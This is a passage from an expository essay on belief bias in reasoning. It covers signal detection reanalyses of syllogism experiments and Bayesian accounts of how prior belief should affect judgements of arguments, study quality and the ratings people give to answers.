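Subtracting the second line from the first gives H − F = r, so the gap between the two acceptance rates measures reasoning and doesn't depend on guessing. Suppose r is 0.4. A person who says yes on 80% of guesses accepts 88% of valid arguments and 48% of invalid ones, while a person who says yes on 30% of guesses accepts 58% and 18%. The gap is 40 points in both cases.

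If people recognise valid arguments more often than invalid ones, or the reverse, the gap also depends on guessing. There are then three unknowns (two values of r, and g) but only two acceptance rates to estimate them from. Klauer and colleagues got more data by telling three groups that one sixth, half or five sixths of the arguments were valid. They assumed that this would change how people guessed but not how they reasoned. Their analysis agreed with the existing theories that believability affects reasoning.

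It did not settle which theory was right. Klauer and colleagues said their data refuted one version of the mental-model theory. Garnham and Oakhill answered that Klauer and colleagues had translated the theory wrongly and that it could explain all the data. Klauer and Musch responded in *Accounting for Belief Bias in a Mental Model Framework?* (2005).

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists had long used to study perception and memory, assumes that each argument gives people some impression of support, rather than leaving them simply knowing or not knowing that it is valid. The impression varies from one argument to the next, and people judge the argument valid if it exceeds a criterion. Researchers in this field call the impression "argument strength", but it is a feeling about whether the conclusion follows, not a likelihood ratio.

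In the usual version, the impressions made by valid arguments form a bell curve, and those made by invalid arguments form another, lower on average but equally wide. Two quantities describe a person's performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, so it is 0 for someone who cannot tell valid arguments from invalid ones. The criterion, c, is the point above which the person says yes, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the person accepts arguments readily.

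Suppose people's discriminability is 1 whether or not they believe the conclusion, but they use a lenient criterion for believable conclusions and a stricter one for unbelievable ones.

| | Believable (lenient) | Unbelievable (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 93% | 69% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 69% | 31% |
| Gap | 24 points | 38 points |
| z(H) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| z(F) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
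| d′ | 1 | 1 |
| c | −1 | 0 |

These people reason equally well in both columns, yet the gap is 14 points larger for unbelievable conclusions, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of better reasoning. The gap shrinks under the lenient criterion because acceptance of valid arguments is already near 100% and has little room to rise.

A criterion can also be too strict to produce this pattern. If c rose to 1 for unbelievable conclusions, people would accept 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the gap would again be 24 points. A shift in the criterion therefore produces the familiar interaction only if the criterion is further from the midpoint for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones.

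The mistake is in the inference from percentages to reasoning, so testing more participants would not expose it. The 14-point difference in the example is real and would turn up in every replication, and larger samples would make it more statistically significant.

### The 2010 reanalysis

Whether the gap in percentages measures reasoning depends on which model of judgement is right. Researchers can test the models by plotting H against F as people become readier to say yes, while their ability stays constant. This plot is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. In the guessing model, H and F both rise in proportion to g, so the points lie on a straight line. In signal detection theory, they lie on a curve that bows towards the top left corner, which represents a perfect judge who accepts every valid argument and no invalid ones.

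Dube, Rotello and Heit built such plots in 2010 from confidence ratings. Participants judged each syllogism valid or invalid and then rated their confidence, which together gave a six-point scale from very sure it is invalid to very sure it is valid. Counting only the top rating as a yes gives one pair of acceptance rates, counting the top two gives another, and so on, for five points on the plot. In one experiment they also varied the proportion of valid arguments.

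The plots were curved in all three experiments. In the first to use believable and unbelievable conclusions, 38 people judged 32 syllogisms each, and the points for both kinds of conclusion fell along the same curve. The points for believable conclusions were further up the curve, where people accept more valid and more invalid arguments. If people had reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions, those points would have formed a separate curve nearer the top left corner. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is only a shift in the criterion, and that the better reasoning earlier researchers had been trying to explain was a statistical false positive.

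If they were right, psychologists had spent decades studying an artifact of the percentages. Crane (2015) reports in *Debiasing Reasoning* that when Heit and Rotello applied signal detection analysis in 2014, they found that attempts to correct belief bias by improving people's reasoning had changed only how readily people said yes. Instructions may make people warier of plausible conclusions without helping them see which arguments are valid.

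### Klauer and Kellen's objection

Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 by reanalyzing Dube and colleagues' data along with older data. They argued that the plots are straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they had in most belief bias research. Plots made from confidence ratings may curve because of how people use the scale, in which case the curve would reveal little about how they reason. Klauer and Kellen also found that the guessing model fit the older data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and the 2010 data somewhat better. They concluded that misinterpreted necessity could account for the 2010 results and that belief bias is more than a change in how readily people call an argument valid.

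Dube, Rotello and Heit defended their conclusion in a reply the same year, "The belief bias effect is aptly named". Researchers can try to settle the disagreement without confidence ratings, by using payments or information about how many arguments are valid to shift people's criteria. But people tend to shift them only a little, and the points then lie too close together to show whether the line bends.

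Another objection would apply even if the curves were real. Klauer and Kellen raised it, and Singmann and Kellen (2014) developed it in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*. Signal detection analysis locates the criterion only relative to the two bell curves. In the worked example, people could have lowered their criterion by one unit for believable conclusions, or they could have kept the same criterion while every argument for a believable conclusion, valid or invalid, seemed one unit better supported. Acceptance would be 93% and 69% either way. In the second case, belief would have changed how good the arguments seemed rather than lowered the bar for accepting them.

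Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these possibilities by varying which conclusions each person saw. Memory research suggests that people often don't shift their criterion from one item to the next, so it is doubtful that they would do so when believable and unbelievable conclusions appear in random order. Stephens and colleagues therefore gave 40 students only believable conclusions, 39 only unbelievable ones, and 38 a mixture. The premises contained nonsense words ("No beers are krabbers"), so only the conclusions could be believable or unbelievable.

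They reasoned that if belief makes arguments look better supported, each group would set its criterion to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups would have similar acceptance rates. If belief lowers the bar, the group with believable conclusions would say yes more often. It did, and the effects matched those in the mixed condition. Discriminability didn't change, although the percentages showed the usual interaction. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) repeat this conclusion in the title of their journal article, *Belief bias is response bias*.

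Stephens and colleagues' model also addressed the criticism that the standard model doesn't predict a kink seen in ROC plots made from a verdict and a later confidence rating. The kink occurs where the "valid" and "invalid" answers meet. They treated the confidence rating as a second judgement, made from a noisy memory of the first plus anything the person had noticed since.

The comparison between groups is ingenious but not decisive, because it works only if people set their criterion by the arguments they see. Students may instead have arrived with a fixed idea of how convincing an argument must be to count as valid. Those who saw only believable conclusions would then say yes more often without lowering their criterion, because the arguments seemed more convincing to them.

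### Averages and individuals

Trippas, Handley and Verde accepted signal detection theory but doubted that belief never affects reasoning. In *The SDT model of belief bias* (2013), they compared simple syllogisms, which people can judge from a single mental model, with complex ones that require several. Believability affected accuracy only on the complex ones. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to answer quickly, and also among people with low cognitive capacity. Mental-model theorists should expect these results, because searching for counterexamples requires time, ability and a problem with more than one model.

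The same researchers then removed the criterion from the task in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) by showing people two syllogisms together and asking which was valid. Because people had to choose exactly one, a general readiness to say yes could not affect their answers. The researchers found no belief bias in two experiments. But when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Two further experiments confirmed this and linked it to cognitive ability and a more analytic style of thinking. The researchers were surprised to find no effect when both arguments were visible, but seeing them together may have encouraged people to compare their structure.

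A much larger analysis by Trippas and colleagues at first seemed to support Dube and colleagues. It used the original answers of 993 people from 22 studies with confidence ratings. Discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Given the data, a difference of practically zero was about seven times as credible as before.

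They also addressed a problem with pooling people's answers. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1, but the stricter one accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, while the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their averages are 57% and 28%, which give a d′ of 0.76. If people's criteria vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling can create a difference in reasoning that no individual has, or hide one that everyone has. Pooling can also make the two bell curves appear to have different widths. Dube and colleagues had reported such a difference, which would make the simple formula for d′ unreliable. When Trippas and colleagues modelled people, studies and syllogisms separately, the widths were about equal, so the simple formula seems good enough for ordinary yes-or-no answers, provided that researchers allow for differences between people.

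Averages can hide systematic differences between people. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The tempting answer is 5, but each worker takes 100 days to make a widget, so the correct answer is 100. Trippas and colleagues compared people who solved at least one problem with those who solved none.

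| | People | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one | 111 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Solved none | 71 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more reflective people judged arguments considerably better when they doubted the conclusion. The others judged both kinds of argument poorly, if anything doing slightly better when the conclusion was believable. The older transitive-chain theory had predicted such an advantage, on the assumption that unbelievable statements are harder to keep in mind. Trippas and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently, so that different theories are right about different people and the effects partly cancel when results are averaged.

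The comparison comes from a single study, and solving one puzzle out of three is a rough way to identify reflective people. But the result agrees with the experiments of 2013 and 2014, and together they make it hard to maintain that belief never affects reasoning. The evidence on ability and thinking style comes almost entirely from Trippas and various collaborators, so it would be stronger if other researchers had found the same thing.

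### Agreement and dispute

Nobody in this dispute denies that people can distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones to some extent, or that they accept believable conclusions more readily. Most would also agree that an interaction between validity and believability in acceptance rates doesn't by itself show that reasoning has changed, since Klauer and colleagues and Dube and colleagues both made that point despite being on opposite sides of the dispute.

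The original interaction remains, however, when d′ is calculated from the 1983 percentages. For believable and unbelievable conclusions respectively, d′ is 0 and 1.30 in Experiment 1, 0.67 and 1.43 in Experiment 2, and 0.90 and 1.63 in Experiment 3. On the standard model, a shift in criterion cannot explain differences of this size. The percentages pool answers from small groups, so the risks of averaging just described apply, but to explain the differences, averaging would have to lower d′ much more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones.

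One possible reason for the conflicting results is that some experiments gave people many more syllogisms to judge than others. Each student in the first 1983 experiment judged four, and Klauer and colleagues gave their participants eight to twelve. Dube and colleagues and most later researchers who used signal detection gave theirs 32 or 64. People facing a long series of abstract puzzles may stop looking for counterexamples, which would shrink any advantage for unbelievable conclusions.

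Winiger and colleagues tested 354 people online with only eight complex syllogisms each. They added "I don't know" as an answer, which provides enough data to estimate reasoning and guessing without confidence ratings or changes in the proportion of valid arguments. They found strong evidence that people guessed yes more often when the conclusion was believable, with Bayes factors between 16 and 232 depending on the assumptions. The Bayes factors for a difference in reasoning were all 2 or less, which is too weak to show whether there was one. Short tests therefore don't reliably bring back the effect on reasoning, although these participants were paid 10 cents plus a possible 50-cent bonus and may not have tried very hard.

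The studies also cover a narrow range of arguments. There are 512 possible forms of syllogism, of which 27 are valid, but 21 of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis drew on the same 16. For those forms, the best-supported view is that belief changes how readily most people accept an argument, and also how well some people reason when the problem is hard and they have the time and inclination to work on it. It remains unclear whether people accept believable conclusions more readily because they set a lower bar or because the arguments look better to them, and acceptance rates alone may never be enough to tell.

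## When a conclusion's plausibility should count: the Bayesian account from 2004

In a syllogism experiment, it is a mistake to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, because only validity counts. Validity is little help in judging everyday arguments, and in 2004 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn proposed using probability theory instead. On their account, how much an argument should convince people depends partly on how strongly they already believed its conclusion. Some of what psychologists had counted as bias might therefore be good reasoning.

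### From validity to degrees of support

Oaksford and Hahn started with arguments from a lack of evidence, such as "this drug is not toxic because trials found no toxic effects." They treated such an argument like the result of a medical test, whose value depends on the test's sensitivity and selectivity. In the drug example, sensitivity is the probability that a trial finds toxic effects if the drug is toxic, and selectivity is the probability that it finds none if the drug is safe.

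Suppose a trial has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a selectivity of 0.95, and the drug is as likely to be toxic as not. If the trial finds toxic effects, the probability that the drug is toxic is, by Bayes' theorem, 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 0.94. If it finds none, the probability that the drug is safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83. The argument from a lack of evidence is weaker but still good. When the prior is 0.5, the argument from a positive result is stronger for any informative test whose selectivity exceeds its sensitivity. Oaksford and Hahn point out that many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition.

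The same analysis explains why "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is so weak. Nobody has a test that would reveal the absence of ghosts, so the lack of a proof is about equally probable whether or not ghosts exist. Most people also start with a low prior probability that ghosts exist.

Unlike the drug argument, the ghost argument uses a lack of evidence to show that something exists. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that even this form can be sound. Suppose someone asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. The organiser's reply means very little if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith must be coming.

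They tested the idea on 72 students, using arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. For the library, students gave an average of 6.2 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was missing. They gave 4.0 to the argument that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue didn't say it was there. The ghost-like form was therefore more convincing for the library, but it was less convincing than the other form on two of the four topics.

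Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extended the approach to slippery slopes and circular arguments, and tested experimentally whether people's ratings respond to the factors that matter in a Bayesian analysis. For slippery slopes, these include how bad the predicted outcome would be. "Legalizing cannabis will lead to an increase in heroin consumption" is a stronger objection than the same prediction about reggae music, even if both outcomes are equally likely.

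Circular arguments are harder to assess, because people's belief in the conclusion affects how they interpret the evidence. Hahn and Oaksford compare the argument that God exists because the Bible, which is the word of God, says so with the argument that electrons exist because cloud chambers show 3 cm tracks, which are the signature of electrons. Both arguments presuppose their conclusions, since the tracks can't be the signature of electrons if there are no electrons. But physicists accept arguments like the second all the time. Hahn and Oaksford explain the difference by how many other explanations the evidence has. The Bible could plausibly have come to be written in many other ways, so its text only slightly raises the probability that God exists.

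Validity still matters in this theory. If the premises of a valid argument have a 0.9 probability of all being true, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9. An invalid form does not guarantee this. In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) argue that a general preference for valid arguments follows from Bayesian principles, even when the premises come from a source that may be unreliable.

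By the same guarantee, someone who gives "Some cigarettes are not addictive" a probability of 0.05 cannot consistently give more than 0.05 to any set of premises that entails it. A person who finds a conclusion absurd therefore has good reason to doubt the premises and to deny that the argument makes the conclusion credible. This would excuse the students of 1983 if the experimenters had asked them whether the argument was convincing, but the experimenters told them to assume the premises were true and asked only what followed from them.

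### An experiment with prior belief and evidence

Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment used short dialogues in which one character tries to convince another. They varied whether the evidence was positive or negative, whether it came from one study or 50, and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. All three affected how convincing people found the arguments. But the dialogues covered only two topics, and the listeners stated their prior beliefs in stilted lines such as "I weakly believe that this drug has no side effects".

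Hahn and colleagues wrote more natural dialogues for their 2005 paper. In one, Adam is either "fairly convinced" or "sort of" believes that privatising public transport is beneficial, depending on the version. Brenda says he can be certain, because she read an interview with a non-governmental research body that found better service and lower costs. In the less reliable version, her evidence is a television interview with people in the street. The dialogues covered four topics, and each dialogue also had a version with an argument for the opposite claim. The 73 participants, students and staff at Cardiff University, rated how convinced Adam should now be in all 32 combinations, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (totally).

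| What varied | Average rating, higher version | Average rating, lower version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the source | 5.58 | 3.21 | 2.37 |
| Positive or negative claim | 4.53 | 4.27 | 0.26 |
| Listener's prior belief | 4.47 | 4.32 | 0.15 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but the source had about 16 times the effect of the prior. Part of the reason may be that "fairly convinced" and "sort of believe" are close in meaning. Even so, if these phrases meant probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, and Brenda's argument had a likelihood ratio of 3, Adam's probability after hearing it should be 0.90 or 0.82, respectively. On a ten-point scale that worked like a probability, the difference would be 0.8 points, more than five times what the researchers found.

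The averages are also strangely low. Adam starts out inclined to believe the claim and then hears another reason for it, so he should end up at least as convinced as before. But when the reason came from people in the street, participants put him at 3.2 out of 10. They may not have used 5 to mean even odds. Or they may have rated how good Brenda's argument was instead of how convinced Adam ended up. If so, they gave the prior too little weight, which is the opposite of belief bias.

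The experiment is limited evidence about belief bias because the prior belonged to a character in the dialogue. It shows that people think a listener's prior should make some difference to how convinced the listener ends up, but not how people use their own priors when they assess an argument.

### One drug trial and three rankings

Bayesian researchers have used "argument strength" to mean different things. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) used it for the posterior probability of the conclusion. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave the likelihood ratio as one way to measure how much an argument changes belief in the conclusion. In *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, Godden and Zenker (2016) measure that change by subtracting the prior from the posterior, and note that other measures are possible.

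These measures can disagree about which argument is best. Suppose researchers run the trial described above, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a selectivity of 0.95, on three substances: an old drug that doctors already think is probably safe, a new drug that nobody knows much about, and a vitamin that hardly anyone suspects of being toxic.

| Argument | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Posterior minus prior |
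|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old drug is safe, because the trial found no toxic effects | 0.90 | 4.75 | **0.98** | 0.08 |
| The new drug is safe, because the trial found no toxic effects | 0.50 | 4.75 | 0.83 | **0.33** |
| The vitamin is toxic, because the trial found toxic effects | 0.02 | **16** | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The argument about the old drug has the most probable conclusion, the one about the new drug changes a reader's mind the most, and the one about the vitamin has the strongest evidence. Three reviewers might therefore agree about every number in the table and still each pick a different argument as the strongest.

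Only the likelihood ratio gives the two drugs the same score. This seems right for assessing the argument, since the same trial produced the same result in both cases. The posterior is the better guide for a doctor deciding what to prescribe. Subtracting the prior from the posterior is useful for predicting which argument will change the most minds, but a high score may only mean that the audience was undecided.

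Eva and Hartmann discuss another measure, which Niki Pfeifer proposed in 2013. An argument scores well if its premises confine the probability of its conclusion to a narrow, high range. Eva and Hartmann object that the measure describes a person's beliefs at a single moment, so it doesn't show how learning the premises should change those beliefs. The same objection applies to using the posterior alone.

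### Relevance and sufficiency

Philosophers of informal logic, the study of everyday arguments, often say that a good argument needs premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. Godden and Zenker translate these conditions into probabilities, which shows where the prior matters.

They define the impact of a reason as the number by which it multiplies the probability of the claim:

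impact = posterior / prior = P(reason | claim) / P(reason)

A reason is relevant in a claim's favour if its impact is above 1, which happens exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1. So two people who agree on the likelihood ratio will agree on whether the reason is relevant in the claim's favour, however much they disagree about the claim itself (unless one of them is already certain).

A reason is sufficient if it raises the claim's probability from below a threshold of acceptance to at least that threshold. Its impact must therefore be at least the threshold divided by the prior, so people with different priors can properly disagree about whether a reason is sufficient. The threshold depends on the context and can range from "more likely than not" to near certainty.

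In the laptop example, answer B is that the memory is faulty, and its evidence is log errors with a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose raters accept a diagnosis once its probability reaches 0.80.

| Prior for faulty memory | Impact of the log errors | Impact needed | Posterior | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16 | 0.51 | No |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.97 | Yes |

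The rater who thinks faulty memory least likely learns the most from the argument, but is the only one who should find it insufficient. This rater can reject the diagnosis without bias, but would be wrong to call the log errors irrelevant, because they made the diagnosis ten times as probable. Answer A, which says the battery has worn out because it no longer holds its charge, neither makes its conclusion more probable nor lifts it over the threshold. Its impact is 1, and the conclusion's prior of 0.90 was already above the threshold.

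The remaining condition, acceptability, concerns whether the premises are true. If the rater is only 70% sure that answer B has read the log correctly, their confidence in the conclusion should change only part of the way. The posterior is an average of its values with and without the errors, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose such errors appear in 40% of logs from laptops with bad memory and 2% of the others. For the rater who began at 0.20, the two values are 0.83 and 0.13, and the weighted average is 0.62. The diagnosis is then no longer acceptable, although nothing is wrong with the inference.

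Godden and Zenker warn against discarding weak reasons because none is sufficient on its own. In one of their examples, a claim starts with a probability of 0.17 and has four independent reasons for it, each with a probability of 0.25 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false. The first reason raises the claim's probability to 0.25, the second to 0.36, the third to just under 0.5, and the fourth to 0.61. Someone who discarded each reason as insufficient would still be at 0.17.

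### Judging impact and judging probability

Putting impact and probability on separate lines of a form won't help much if raters can't tell the two apart. The best evidence that they can comes from Tentori and colleagues, who found that people judge impact better than probability. In the same study, people's impact judgements predicted the direction of their errors about probability. The researchers concluded that inductive reasoning relies more on estimating impact than on working out posterior probabilities.

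Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which two conclusions are equally probable but the evidence supports only one of them. A third of the shapes in a set are black and two thirds are white, but half the circles are black. Somebody draws a shape and says it is a circle. This supports the conclusion that the shape is black, because it raises that probability from 0.33 to 0.5, and counts against white, which falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

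The same group ran three experiments of this kind, which Pighin, Tentori and Mangiarulo summarise in *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments* (2022). Participants briefly saw a set of figures, learned one feature of a figure picked from the set, and predicted its other feature. Their judgements were systematically distorted towards whatever the evidence supported, which would be black with these shapes.

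People in these studies let the impact of evidence affect their judgements of probability, whereas in belief bias the probability of the conclusion affects judgements of the argument. The difference may arise because the participants had no opinions about which shape would turn up, or about most of what happens in a laboratory task, so the evidence was the most noticeable thing they had to go on. A rater who has used laptops for years already has an opinion about batteries. The finding that people judge impact well may therefore depend on conditions in which belief had little chance to interfere.

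### Whether a result should affect the rating of a study

In 1993, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler studied how scientists' beliefs affect their assessment of research. In one study, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports. In another, he surveyed parapsychologists, who study phenomena such as extrasensory perception, and sceptics of the subject. In both studies, scientists rated a report more highly when its results agreed with their beliefs. Among the graduate students, the effect was larger for those with strong beliefs.

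Masnick and Zimmerman found a similar effect in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*. Before reading about a study, 94 people said what they expected it to show, and they rated its methods more highly if the result matched their expectation.

Koehler offered a Bayesian argument that this pattern might be defensible, although it looks like bias because a reader's expectations have no effect on how well a study was done. Koehler also gave reasons against judging science this way. The psychologist Keith Stanovich defends people's reliance on their beliefs more broadly. In his Quillette article *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019), he writes that most biases are easy to expose as errors, but that it is "shockingly hard" to do the same for myside bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's beliefs. He argues that it is rational in most realistic situations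 to use a prior belief when evaluating new evidence.

An example shows how far this defence goes. A reader gives a claim a prior probability of 0.9. A test of the claim has a 0.5 probability of being sound, in which case it gives the correct result. Otherwise it is faulty and gives either result with equal probability. The reader can't tell whether the test is sound or faulty.

The test can support the claim in two ways. The test may be sound and the claim true, with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. Or the test may be faulty and the coin may land on the side that supports the claim, with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the test supports the claim, the probability that it is sound is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64. If it contradicts the claim, that probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 0.17.

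The reader should therefore think better of the test when it agrees with the claim, just as people distrust a bathroom scale that shows they have lost 20 kilos overnight. A rating of the test's quality can reasonably depend on its result. A sceptic who gives the same claim a prior of 0.1 should think worse of a supporting test, and put the probability that it is sound at 0.17.

These changes in the rating have to average out to zero. Before seeing the result, the reader expects support with a probability of 0.70 and contradiction with a probability of 0.30, and 0.70 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.17 is about 0.5, the original rating. A believer's rating should therefore drop further after a surprise than it rises after a confirmation. Someone whose ratings go up on average has made an error. Researchers later applied this principle to AI systems as the martingale test.

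### Counting the prior twice

The report's strength as evidence is separate from the quality of the test. If the claim is true, the test supports it with probability 0.75, because a sound test always supports a true claim and a faulty one does so half the time. If the claim is false, only a faulty test can support it, which happens with probability 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, whatever the reader's prior. Prior odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, a posterior probability of 0.964.

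The reader now thinks the test is sound with a probability of 0.64, but it would be a mistake to redo the calculation with that figure in place of 0.5, which would give a likelihood ratio of 4.6 and a posterior of 0.976. The reader trusts the test more only because it agreed with a claim they already believed, and that belief is already in the prior odds. The calculation also already includes doubts about the test, which reduce the ratio to 3. Without them, a supporting report would have proved the claim.

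The difference between 0.964 and 0.976 is hardly worth an argument. It is larger when the report goes against the reader.

| | Prior 0.90, test supports | Prior 0.90, test contradicts | Prior 0.10, test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the test is sound, given its report | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correct likelihood ratio | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Correct posterior | 0.964 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ratio after counting the prior twice | 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
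| Posterior after counting the prior twice | 0.976 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

A believer who uses the prior twice drops only from 0.90 to 0.87 after a contradicting report, when they should drop to 0.75. A sceptic who does the same rises only from 0.10 to 0.13 after a supporting report, when they should rise to 0.25.

The errors build up over several reports. Suppose both people read reports of two separate tests of this kind, the first supporting the claim and the second contradicting it. The reports cancel out, so neither person's belief should change. If they count their priors twice, the believer goes from 0.90 to 0.97 and the sceptic from 0.10 to 0.03, and each will think the evidence was on their side. Psychologists have looked for this kind of divergence in experiments on political arguments since 1979. If the sceptic instead reads three supporting reports and then a contradicting one, they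 should finish at 0.50, but counting the prior twice leaves them back at their starting point of 0.10.

The higher figure for soundness is useful for judging other claims. If the same test goes on to support a second claim unrelated to the first, 4.6 is the correct likelihood ratio for the new report. When a laboratory keeps reporting things its readers have good reason to believe, they gain some reason to trust it on questions where they have no opinion. But it is a mistake to count that added trust as further evidence for the claim that produced it.

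Other people's priors can also affect the likelihood ratio. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result should carry more weight if it supports a theory the researcher had opposed. It should if researchers' beliefs affect what they report, but not otherwise. For example, a supporter might report favourable results 90% of the time if the theory is true and 50% of the time if it is false, while an opponent might report them 50% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 from the supporter and 5 from the opponent.

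The example supports Koehler's Bayesian argument but only partly supports Stanovich's defence. Readers may use their priors to judge whether a study is sound and to decide what to believe after reading it, but not to decide how strongly its result supports the claim. Ratings alone don't show why readers preferred the study that agreed with their beliefs. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* points out that people may discount an unwelcome claim because their existing belief rests on many reliable sources, or because the belief makes them feel good about themselves. Hahn and Harris (2014) compare several meanings of "bias" with models of correct reasoning, and use the comparison to question the evidence that people believe what they want to believe.

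### Which questions the prior should affect

The defence of quality ratings works because the reader can't see whether the test is sound. When the reader can see everything that matters, the test's outcome adds no information about its soundness. Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019) tested people in a situation like this in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*.

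They asked 98 psychology students to assess a fictitious doctor who had to decide whether a woman was carrying one baby or twins. The doctor knew that 90% or 95% of such pregnancies involved one baby, and had the result of a test that was right 70% or 75% of the time. With these figures, one baby is always the more reasonable diagnosis, because the probability of twins is at most 0.25 even when the test result is twins. The students saw all this information and also learned how many babies there really were, which the doctor could not have known. They then said whether the doctor's diagnosis was reasonable. Their answers, converted to percentages, were as follows.

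| | Diagnosis turned out right | Diagnosis turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor chose the more probable diagnosis | 67% | 54% |
| Doctor chose the less probable diagnosis | 59% | 39% |

The percentages are the share of judgements that called the diagnosis reasonable. Being right raised approval by about 16 points, and choosing the more probable diagnosis raised it by about 12. Students were therefore slightly more likely to approve of a doctor who chose the less probable diagnosis and was right than one who chose the more probable diagnosis and was wrong. The students could see the information the doctor had, and the actual number of babies can't change whether the doctor reasoned well from it. Letting the outcome affect their judgement was therefore an error, whereas Koehler's findings need not show one.

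Koehler's scientists fall in between. The effect of agreement was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. The Bayesian defence would predict this, because a published report describes its randomisation but leaves out much of what determines whether a study was well done. But bias can also have more influence when a question is vague, so the pattern doesn't show whether the scientists were being rational.

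Whether belief in the conclusion is a legitimate influence therefore depends on the wording of the question.

| Question to the rater | Should belief in the conclusion affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | No |
| How much more probable is this evidence if the conclusion is true than if it is false? | No |
| How probable is the conclusion now? | Yes |
| Is this argument enough to make the conclusion acceptable? | Yes |
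| Is the method behind this result sound? | Yes, as far as the rater can't check the method directly |
| Was the decision reasonable, given what the person knew? | No, if the rater can see everything the person knew |

"Is this a good answer?" is not in the table because it could mean any of these. The row about methods is the hardest to apply to an AI answer that comes with a reasoning chain, the written steps leading to the answer. A rater who can check each step doesn't need to consider how plausible the answer is, but one who can't follow the steps may reasonably trust them more when they lead to a plausible answer. That rating then includes the rater's opinion of the answer, so a developer who treats it as separate evidence that the answer is right counts that opinion twice.

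Raters can reduce the problem by writing down their prior before they read the argument. *The Bayesian audit*, a 2026 procedure for checking whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence, begins by stating what a study claims and how probable that was before seeing the data. Where people can't agree on one prior, it uses a range. For answer B, a rater could first record a prior of 0.20 for faulty memory, then read the argument and record a likelihood ratio of 20. The laptop repairer who started at 0.60 could then apply that ratio to their own prior and ignore the rater's.

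## Everyday arguments: experiments from 1979 to 2026

A newspaper column or an AI answer usually offers a few sentences of evidence that make its conclusion more probable without proving it. Most of the reasoning people have to judge is like this, rather than a syllogism, so psychologists have also asked people to rate ordinary arguments on subjects such as capital punishment, spanking and gun control. They compared the ratings with what each person already believed.

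The findings about syllogisms may not carry over to everyday arguments. A syllogism has one right answer whatever its subject, but the strength of an everyday argument depends on its content, and people who know different things can reasonably disagree about it. Everyday arguments can also have more controversial conclusions. Almost everyone agrees that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but people disagree about whether abortion should be legal, and many of them care a great deal. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, distinguish holding a deep opinion from finding a statement believable.

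In three studies reported in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) asked liberals and conservatives to judge syllogisms that supported liberal or conservative views. Both groups had trouble recognising when arguments against their own views were valid and when arguments for them were invalid. Belief bias therefore also occurs when people disagree about the conclusion. The researchers describe this as ideology impairing people's reasoning, but people would also make both kinds of error if they were simply more willing to call an argument valid when they agreed with its conclusion.

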